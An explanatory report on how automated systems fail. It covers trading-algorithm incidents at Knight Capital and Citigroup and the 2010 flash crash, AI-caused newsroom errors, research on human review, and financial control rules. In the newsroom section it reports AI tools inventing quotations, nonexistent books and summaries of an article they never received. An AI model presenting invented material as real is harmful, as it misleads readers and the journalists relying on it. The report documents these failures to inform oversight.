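A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a market fall. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. The report does not name the investor, but Daly identifies it in *The Telltale Trade* as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The investor used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

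High volume normally means that a market can absorb more selling. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, as high-frequency firms did that afternoon. An algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade. If volume then jumps to 50,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands, it sells 4,500, even though the number of investors who want to keep them hasn't risen.

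| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The futures are at their low, and an automatic safeguard pauses trading in them for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures soon start to recover |
| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange restricts trading in Procter & Gamble shares |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach a low of $39.37 |
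| 3:08 | The futures are almost back to their level before the fall |

By the time of the pause, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Nobody switched the algorithm off at that point, and it kept selling as prices recovered.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, credited the pause with helping the recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, but the stock market had no equivalent safeguard and kept falling, which supports the claim. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but according to CME Group, orders then went to other venues, where there may have been fewer buyers. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so sellers could not go elsewhere during the pause.

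Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from small investors, some of whom had stop-loss orders that triggered sales as prices fell. Professional firms had systems that automatically halted their trading if the incoming price data looked wrong. These halts protected each firm from trading on bad data, but they also removed buyers when sellers most needed them.

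### The sell order, fast traders and spoofing

Researchers still disagree about how much the large sell order mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would execute immediately against a waiting buyer. If so, it only offered contracts and waited, and other traders pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available. Kirilenko and colleagues report both accounts but do not resolve the contradiction.

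Their own analysis covers the firms on the other side of the trades. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts by how often they traded and how little they held. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts that day or on the three days before, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. An order of 75,000 contracts was far more than these firms would absorb.

During the fall, the high-frequency accounts responded to price changes as they had on the previous three days. This is evidence that they didn't suddenly change their behaviour, but they may still have contributed to the fall. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell considerably further. A program that sells whenever its holdings get too large can work well on ordinary days and still add to a crash.

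Spoofing may also have contributed to the crash. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them, so that other traders see more buying or selling interest than exists. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with spoofing in the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but his plea does not establish that his spoofing caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could not test whether it did, because their data contain only completed trades and a successful spoofer cancels the deceptive orders before they are filled.

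These explanations are compatible. Spoofing could have weakened the market before a large sale overwhelmed it, and fast traders could have worsened the last part of the fall.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders, like the execution algorithm in the earlier example. It also had the fault imagined there and kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent order.

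The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

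In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers during the installation, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

The earliest warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

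When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The main monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

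Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders triggered it there as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so the error also changed the prices other investors paid and received.

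### What a minute of diagnosis cost

Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Spread over 45 minutes, that is:

$460 million / 45 minutes = about $10 million a minute

At that rate, five minutes spent looking for the cause cost about $50 million. The rate is an average, because the $460 million is the final loss on the positions, not a running total from that morning. The rate probably rose when the mistaken fix spread the fault to more servers. The SEC's order does not give the time of that fix. If it came after 20 minutes and doubled the rate, Knight would have lost about $6.6 million a minute before it and $13.1 million a minute afterwards.

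Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the unused $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second if it had been linked to the router. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would be about $140,000.

A limit that tight might also have stopped the router on days when nothing was wrong. SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so shutting it down by mistake would have disrupted many customers' orders. That may be why people hesitate to disconnect a system before they understand the problem. But when a firm is losing $10 million a minute, one late decision can cost as much as many false alarms. Reading the emails would have taken almost no effort, and the first arrived nearly an hour and a half before the losses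 began.

### Citigroup on 2 May 2022

Citigroup had many more automatic checks than Knight, and they blocked most of its mistaken order, but the rest reached the market. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

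A separate fault hid the mistake. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the unit price. The trader looked at the field showing price multiplied by quantity and saw −58,000,000, the expected figure for a $58 million sale.

| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors in-house algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
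| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides those that can be overridden |
| 08:56:40 | Orders start to reach the execution algorithm, and 284 alerts go to the monitoring desk within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader checks a risk system and sees that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk covering for the first |

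Only 18 of the 711 warnings were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. One soft block applied to the value of the whole basket, but its message gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct total for what remained, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

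The trader was, strictly speaking, a human in the loop, but the approval failed. The confirmation box showed the right number, but the trader had just clicked through a long list of warnings and had already seen the expected figure elsewhere on the screen.

The automatic checks did better. Hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion, and another seven orders worth $7 billion were not processed because of missing data and closed markets. The execution algorithm aimed for the volume-weighted average price, so it spread the remaining $189 billion over the day. While it was selling, four other controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion.

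In all, this stopped about 94% of the basket by value. But the basket was so large that the 42 orders that could still trade were worth $24.6 billion, more than 420 times the intended sale. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

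A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk had limits of $2 billion on each stock but no hard limit on the total, a gap that ESMA warns about. Another control, which suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved too far, stopped only eight orders that day. Citigroup had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident.

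Neither monitoring team warned the trader. The covering desk usually dealt with outside clients' orders and did not escalate the 284 alerts. As prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and searched the newswires for the cause. They learned that their own firm was the cause only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

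Selling lasted just under 14 minutes, so the average loss was about $3.5 million a minute. The three and a half minutes between the trader's check of the risk system and the cancellation cost about $12 million, by the same rough method as for Knight.

### When people helped and when they made things worse

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's task | Sell 75,000 futures | Route customers' orders | Sell a basket of shares over the day |
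| Time from first faulty or large order | 13 minutes to the pause | About 45 minutes | Just under 14 minutes |
| What ended it | An automatic pause at the exchange | Knight's staff | The trader, after automatic checks had blocked most of the order |
| Firm's loss | None established | More than $460 million | $48 million |

Human intervention sometimes made matters worse. Knight's technology team spread the fault to more servers, and Citigroup's trader overrode warnings about a real error. The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes a smaller incident at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange's automatic size limit rejected both orders. Staff saw only one rejection, split the purchase into two and managed to send an order for 2 million shares with no price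 limit. They didn't notice that the offsetting sale had been rejected until after the closing auction had ended, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

But people ended the losses at both Knight and Citigroup. The trader at Citigroup recognised the mistake within moments of opening the risk system, because they knew how large the sale should have been. The monitoring desk had 284 alerts about large orders but no record of what anyone had intended. People who know the purpose of an order may therefore be much better able to judge it than a separate team of supervisors.

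The automatic controls were faster but could stop only what they measured. Citigroup's limits on single stocks let through a huge basket of stocks, and in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's restrictions on a few shares did not apply at other venues. The pause in futures trading, which covered the whole market for that contract, worked better.

At both Knight and Citigroup, staff tried to understand the problem while the program kept trading. The firms would have lost less money if staff had stopped the program first and diagnosed the problem afterwards, although stopping has its own risks, since a half-finished hedge leaves a firm exposed.

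### Failures that leave no report

These cases cannot show how often controls work, because regulators rarely publish a report on an error that a control prevented. Suppose firms make 1,000 serious order errors in a year, and automatic checks stop 990, staff catch nine and one reaches the market. The only public report would describe the firm where both the checks and the staff failed, although checks and staff across all the firms had stopped the other 999 errors.

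Even errors that lose money can stay out of public view. In October 2011, Knight's automated quoting system mistakenly used test data after the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC describes this loss, and the Prudential Regulation Authority describes Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018, in investigations of later, much larger failures at the two firms. Both firms had made fixes after the smaller losses, but Knight's were so narrow that they did not prompt a wider review of its controls against faulty orders.

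Enforcement cases are also rare. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first action under its rule on brokers' access to markets. Citigroup paid about £61.6 million to two British regulators. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, was bringing its first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Authority. Both firms settled, so no court tested the regulators' accounts. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

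Investigators also know which warnings turned out to matter. Staff who receive hundreds of irrelevant messages every morning could reasonably stop reading them, so Knight's 97 emails may look more damning in hindsight than they should. How careless the staff were depends partly on how many similar messages they received on ordinary days.

No official report from 2025 or 2026 appears to reconstruct a trading failure by an algorithm or an AI agent in comparable detail. The lack of such a report is weak evidence that AI agents trade safely, because few firms let them trade and investigations take time. The SEC issued its order on Knight more than 14 months after the event, and British regulators issued their notices on Citigroup two years after. If an AI agent caused a similar loss today, the full account might not be public until 2028.

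## Newsroom errors and experiments on human review

The public record of newsroom failures consists mostly of editors' notes, reporting by rivals and complaints from people who were misquoted. It is much less detailed than the SEC's order on Knight, because no regulator collects a newspaper's system logs after a bad article. Still, it often shows who wrote the text, who should have checked it and how the error became public.

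### Four newsroom failures

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of such cases in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The table covers four of them.

| Publisher | Who wrote the text | Who checked it | How the error surfaced | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, from November 2022 | An in-house AI tool, from editors' outlines | An editor, for every article | Another site, Futurism, reported errors | Paused the tool, corrected 41 of 77 articles and changed the bylines |
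| Chicago Sun-Times, May 2025 | A freelance writer using AI, for the syndicator King Features | Nobody at the newspaper | A photo of the page spread on social media | Extended its editorial standards to licensed sections |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | A reporter, with quotations from ChatGPT | Unexplained | The misquoted man objected | Retracted the article, fired the reporter and tightened its AI rules |
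| The New York Times, April 2026 | A reporter, with a quotation from an AI tool | Unexplained | Unexplained | Replaced the quotation and added an editors' note |

Human review at CNET failed to catch errors in the tool's short explainers on personal finance. CNET's editor-in-chief said that a human editor had reviewed each one, according to Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*. Yet one article told readers that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, ABC17 News reported; the interest would be $300. Many of CNET's corrections were for smaller errors, such as incomplete company names, so the share of articles corrected, 41 out of 77, is not the rate of serious errors. Without a similar audit of explainers written by people, that figure also doesn't show that the tool did worse than a person.

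The Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which more than half the books did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, who used AI to write it, admitted that he had not checked the output (*Fictional fiction* (2025)). The newspaper's owner told 404 Media that it had never reviewed sections bought from King Features, because they came from a newspaper publisher and it "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process" (404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same section.

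The error entered the Ars Technica article before any editor saw it. Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site, wanted a tool to extract exact quotations from a blog post by the engineer Scott Shambaugh. The tool would not process the post, so Edwards pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases in the notes for the article. Edwards, who was ill at the time, did not compare them with the blog. To an editor, they would have looked like plausible quotations from an experienced reporter, and only checking the original post would have exposed them. The commentary *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* points out that the site's public explanation does not cover how the quotations escaped checking.

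The New York Times made a similar mistake with Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. An AI tool turned a summary of his views into a quotation, and the newspaper took more than two weeks to correct the error. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist used a tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and made up the summaries.

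Ars Technica and Berlingske both had rules that would have prevented these errors. A written rule is more like the soft warnings at Citigroup than a hard block, because it works only if a person on deadline follows it. Ars Technica has since banned using AI to extract or summarise anything it attributes to a named source. The ban removes the risky step, but the publishing software does not enforce it.

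Tobitt's list is skewed towards errors that outsiders can easily spot. Shambaugh knew what the blog post said, and anyone could look up the missing books. A wrong figure in a routine story about a council budget may go unnoticed. The list also includes breaches of house rules with no reported factual error. In August 2026 the Financial Times put a notice on a Harvard professor's column because the professor had used AI to condense it, while The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. The number of cases is therefore a poor guide to how often AI introduces factual errors into news.

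### Whether people can recognise AI text

Editors do not always recognise AI text, so they may not know to check it more carefully. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under an invented author's name. Kevin Edwards, who edits its opinion section, saw nothing unusual in the column and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived under a different name.

Experiments suggest that most people would have missed it too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly judged whether AI had written a personal profile 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

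In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked online participants to rate news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and AI text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. But about 98% of the fragments came from LLMs. If the 2,318 judgments followed that split, only about 46 were of human text, and the true difference could be as large as 0.3 standard deviations.

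Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 fragments, which would matter to an editor with a long queue. This evidence is weak because the study's figures conflict. It reports 1,054 participants who each rated at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgments. The newest LLM tested was GPT-4o, so the results are also of little use for predicting how current models would fare.

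Some readers are much better than others at recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), each reader judged 60 articles, half written by people and half by LLMs given the same headlines. Readers with little experience of LLMs performed close to chance, but five frequent users were highly accurate. Feedback can also help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts and were told immediately whether they had chosen correctly. They learned to tell the human and AI texts apart.

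Without that experience, professional skill with language may not be enough to identify machine-generated text. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two of them written by ChatGPT-4o, and the average results were inconclusive. None of these experiments tested working news editors.

Recognising AI text would also not be enough, because both AI and human writing can be accurate or inaccurate. An editor who identified the Sun-Times list as AI-written would still have had to look up the books.

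### Whether reviewers miss errors in machine drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied it with 2,784 online workers in the United States, who checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. They also made rejecting a figure more work for some participants by requiring them to correct the errors they flagged.

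Participants who had to make corrections accepted more of the wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. An editor who finds a mistake usually has to fix it or send the article back, so the condition that required corrections is the realistic one for a newsroom. But every participant was checking suggestions from a supposed AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully.

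*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) compared how researchers edited AI-written and human-written scientific abstracts when they didn't know which were which. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts and rated them as more readable, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study attributes the lighter editing mainly to the text itself rather than to the editors' beliefs about AI. The AI abstracts may have needed less work, so lighter editing doesn't prove that the editors missed errors. Still, an editor who stops mainly at clumsy sentences will stop less often in a fluent draft, whether or not its facts are right.

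*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined errors in AI drafts of audio description, the narration that explains a video to blind viewers. Most of the beginners who edited the drafts left some subtle errors in place. One draft described a circle as surrounding the centre of a neuron, when it surrounded the centre of only one part. Another mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen did not show. The beginners could not check it on that screen, just as an editor can't check a quotation without the interview or document it came from.

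Professionals can avoid many bad drafts if they are free to reject them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) covers 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. An automated checker counted 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that medical staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded. But the staff discarded 92% of the drafts, which would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to produce more news. Missing information is also harder to notice than a wrong statement, and some omissions, such as failing to refer a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts the staff used.

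The closest evidence from a newsroom is a small field study without a control group, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025). Five student journalists made 26 short news videos, most of them with an AI tool that turns articles into scripts, and an editor reviewed the results. The editor traced 11 of 15 major problems and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity rather than false facts. The students had spoken the AI's lines on camera without objecting. A typical explanation was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional journalists who later made videos with the tool also accepted such lines.

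These numbers don't show that the AI made the videos worse. The tool's 26 problems were spread over 20 videos, or 1.3 per video. If all eight other problems were in the six videos made without the tool, those also had about 1.3 each. The study is better evidence that journalists can miss faults in a script even while performing it. It also suggests that they improve. Every student's first video had major problems, but later ones generally needed fewer changes as the students learned the tool's tendencies and heard the editor's criticism.

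In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score that was randomly labelled as human or AI. A newsroom could measure its own automation bias in the same way, by giving editors the same article with the same planted error, labelled as either a reporter's draft or a machine's. The difference in how often editors caught the error under each label would show the label's effect, and the average would give the newsroom's catch rate.

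### The arithmetic of review

The catch rate is the share of flawed drafts that reviewers put right before publication. If each flawed draft contains one error:

published errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 200 drafts and an error rate of 5%, 10 drafts contain an error. Editors who catch 80% of them let two through.

| Change | Drafts | Error rate | Catch rate | Published errors |
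|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5% | 80% | 2 |
| Three times the volume | 600 | 5% | 80% | 6 |
| Weaker review | 200 | 5% | 60% | 4 |
| Three times the volume and weaker review | 600 | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Better drafts and weaker review | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | 2 |

When the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the share of errors that get through doubles, from 20% to 40%. With three times as many drafts, the number of published errors rises sixfold, from two to 12. To keep it at two with 600 drafts, editors would have to catch 28 of the 30 flawed ones, or 93%, with a third of the time for each draft unless the newsroom hired more editors.

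A more accurate AI tool doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that reach readers. In the last row, the tool makes half as many errors, but just as many reach readers because editors catch a smaller share of them, either because the remaining errors are subtler or because the editors have come to trust the tool.

The formula also puts an upper limit on CNET's catch rate. Of its 77 published articles, 41 needed correction, so error rate × (1 − catch rate) was about 53%. Even if every draft was flawed, editors fully repaired at most 47% of them. If fewer drafts were flawed, the catch rate was lower still. This calculation assumes that the tool made all the errors, but editors may have introduced some.

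Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one person was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to research, write and check each story. If 5% of 50 daily drafts contained an error and the reporter caught 80% of those errors, the site would publish one every two days. If the reporter caught only 60%, it would publish one a day.

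### What labels do to readers' trust and belief

A publisher that can't check everything might label AI-written text and leave readers to judge it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on policy messages shown to 1,601 Americans. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, with or without an AI label, even though most participants believed the labels (Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*).

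*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested AI labels on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than volunteers do. Participants judged an article to be less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. The two results are compatible, since a reader can doubt an article's accuracy and still absorb its argument.

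The amount of detail in a disclosure of AI use can also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Average trust scores for political articles were almost the same, at 10.6, 10.7 and 10.7. For lifestyle articles they were 9.9, 10.2 and 9.2, with the detailed disclosure scoring lowest. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often, but also to trust the news less and subscribe less. It also describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was compulsory.

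Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to keep quiet, which may help explain why Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures. A label also doesn't guarantee that anyone reviewed the article. In 2025 the publisher of Elle in Belgium told the broadcaster VRT that editors had not reviewed its AI-generated articles. The articles now carry a notice that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. The publisher may have reviewed them since, but readers can't tell from the notice whether it did.

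### The case for automation

Journalists also make mistakes without AI, as the fact checks by Russell and colleagues showed. The useful comparison is between automated and hand-written stories of the same kind, but none of the studies described here includes that comparison for template stories.

Templates will probably do well on simple subjects. A template that copies a company's profit from a database won't transpose two digits, as some of CNET's articles did. But because template errors tend to repeat, the formula for published errors can't be applied to each story separately. If 600 stories use a faulty rule, an editor may catch the fault in the first story and prevent all 600 errors, or miss it and publish them all.

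Automation can also produce stories that would not otherwise exist. Suppose 2% of the roughly 300 earnings stories that AP's reporters wrote each quarter contained an error, compared with 1% of the 3,000 automated ones. The number of stories with errors would rise from 6 to 30, even though the error rate halved. Of the 2,700 additional stories, 27 would contain errors and 2,673 would be correct reports on companies that AP had not covered before. Whether the extra coverage justifies the extra errors depends on how much harm a wrong earnings figure does, and to whom.

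AI offers a similar benefit in local news. Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and The Plain Dealer in Ohio, says AI has let them cover counties they might otherwise ignore, according to Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*. The software searches local websites and sends tips to reporters. It also writes some first drafts, which leaves reporters more time for phone calls and interviews. If a newsroom rejects AI-assisted articles because they are imperfect, a county with no reporter may get no coverage.

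Even a newsroom that assigns staff to review its AI-assisted stories can lose track of who is responsible for them. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at The Plain Dealer, returned from her honeymoon to find her byline on a Cleveland.com story she had neither written nor reviewed. The site called this an error and changed the byline to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools and has staff review the results. Until then, readers with questions about the story would have contacted a reporter who hadn't seen it before it was published.

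## Rules on responsibility, and what inspections find

Trading firms and newspapers can both release a program's output without checking it adequately, but the law treats them differently. Financial regulators tell trading firms how to test, limit, monitor and stop their programs, while most democracies let publishers use any software they like and hold them responsible for what they print.

### Duties before, during and after an order

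Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, covers algorithmic trading. The current text, in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, requires firms to have controls that keep their systems resilient, apply trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. A technical standard, RTS 6, adds the detail. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the table follows the British version, *General organisational requirements*.

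| Stage | What the firm must do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live trading and set limits on its orders, positions and venues | A person chosen by senior management authorises the launch |
| When the software changes | Review the change and record its nature and date | The record names who made the change and who approved it |
| Before each order | Apply automatic limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Risk staff and a designated person must clear any exception |
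| During trading | Monitor in real time and be able to cancel all open orders at once | The trader in charge and an independent risk function |
| After trading | Search the records for signs of manipulation | Monitoring staff report to compliance |
| Every year | Assess the whole system and test it at twice its recent peak load | Risk staff write the report and senior management approves it |

Nothing in the table requires a person to approve individual orders. People authorise the algorithm, and after that they watch it.

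The standard also requires the system to disable an algorithm once it has run its strategy a set number of times, and to keep it disabled until a designated person turns it back on. In the earlier example, a faulty execution algorithm sent 5,000 child orders instead of 500, each for 200 shares. If the system had disabled it after 600 orders, the fund would have bought 120,000 shares instead of a million.

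It is much easier for regulators to set a deadline for software than to write a rule that ensures staff understand an alert. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds, but it requires staff only to respond "in a timely manner". At Citigroup in 2022, the alerts arrived within seconds but staff did not escalate them.

Firms can't pass these duties to a supplier. ESMA wants contracts that let a firm suspend a purchased algorithm without the supplier's consent. A broker that lets clients trade through its connection must apply its own limits to their orders, even if the clients have limits too. These provisions matter more as firms buy more of their important AI systems from suppliers, and firms say they understand those systems less well than the ones they build themselves.

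### The American rule and India's identifiers

The United States puts the main duty on the broker that connects to the market. The SEC adopted this rule six months after the flash crash and published it in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's total credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

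The rule covers both orders that a person types and orders that a program generates, so it needs no definition of algorithmic trading and would apply to an AI agent without amendment. But it doesn't require the kind of testing that RTS 6 does, and it doesn't cover futures, the market where the large sale of May 2010 took place.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has focused on identifying algorithms. Under a framework it announced in February 2025 for small investors, exchanges register algorithms and every algorithmic order carries an identifier. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if the algorithms send more than a set number of orders per second.

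SEBI calls an algorithm a "white box" if users can see and reproduce its logic, and a "black box" if they can't. Anyone offering a black box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a report on it. Most trading agents based on LLMs would presumably count as black boxes. An identifier lets the exchange find every order from a faulty algorithm, even if hundreds of investors are using it through different brokers, but it can't prevent a bad order.

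### Circuit breakers

Exchanges must also protect the market when a firm's own controls fail. The European Commission's *regulatory technical standards specifying organisational requirements of trading venues* (2016) supplement Article 48 of MiFID II, which requires venues to have resilient systems that can handle peak message volumes. Venues must also be able to slow the flow of orders and to halt trading after a large price move.

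In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Individual shares also have price bands, usually 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies. If trading can't get back inside the band within 15 seconds, all venues pause trading in that share for five minutes, so traders can't send their orders elsewhere as they did in May 2010.

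A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing what caused the price move or whether the sellers were AI agents. But the market-wide rule applies only to falls, so it could not have stopped the rise after the false tariff headline of April 2025. The prospect of a halt can also make traders rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it the same week, after it ended trading early on two of the first four days.

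### Personal liability in Britain

Under Britain's senior managers regime, financial firms must assign responsibility for each important area to a named manager. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify each year that staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

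In the 2024 speech about deep trading agents, Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. The regime is well suited to this, because a manager can't blame the agent. What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when even the developers can't predict what the agent will learn. A manager who tested the agent thoroughly, limited its positions and acted on alerts would have a strong defence, even if the agent then did serious damage.

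### What inspections found

After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA reported in February 2026 that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". It also said that countries had differed in how they supervised governance, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026).

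The briefing's guidance suggests what some of the weaknesses were. Traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. The head of a trading desk doesn't count as an independent monitor of its traders. Nor does the IT department, because it lacks the authority to challenge them. ESMA also wants firms to record how often each control is triggered, which would help them find limits too loose to stop anything.

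The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is more favourable. It covers ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Most kept complete lists of their algorithms and introduced new ones slowly, often starting with small pilot trades.

The weaknesses were mainly in the people and procedures around the software. At some firms, compliance staff didn't know enough about the algorithms to challenge the traders, or nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for a control. Firms that used suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. Some firms' own simulations were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Sometimes a few staff had to investigate a very large number of market abuse alerts.

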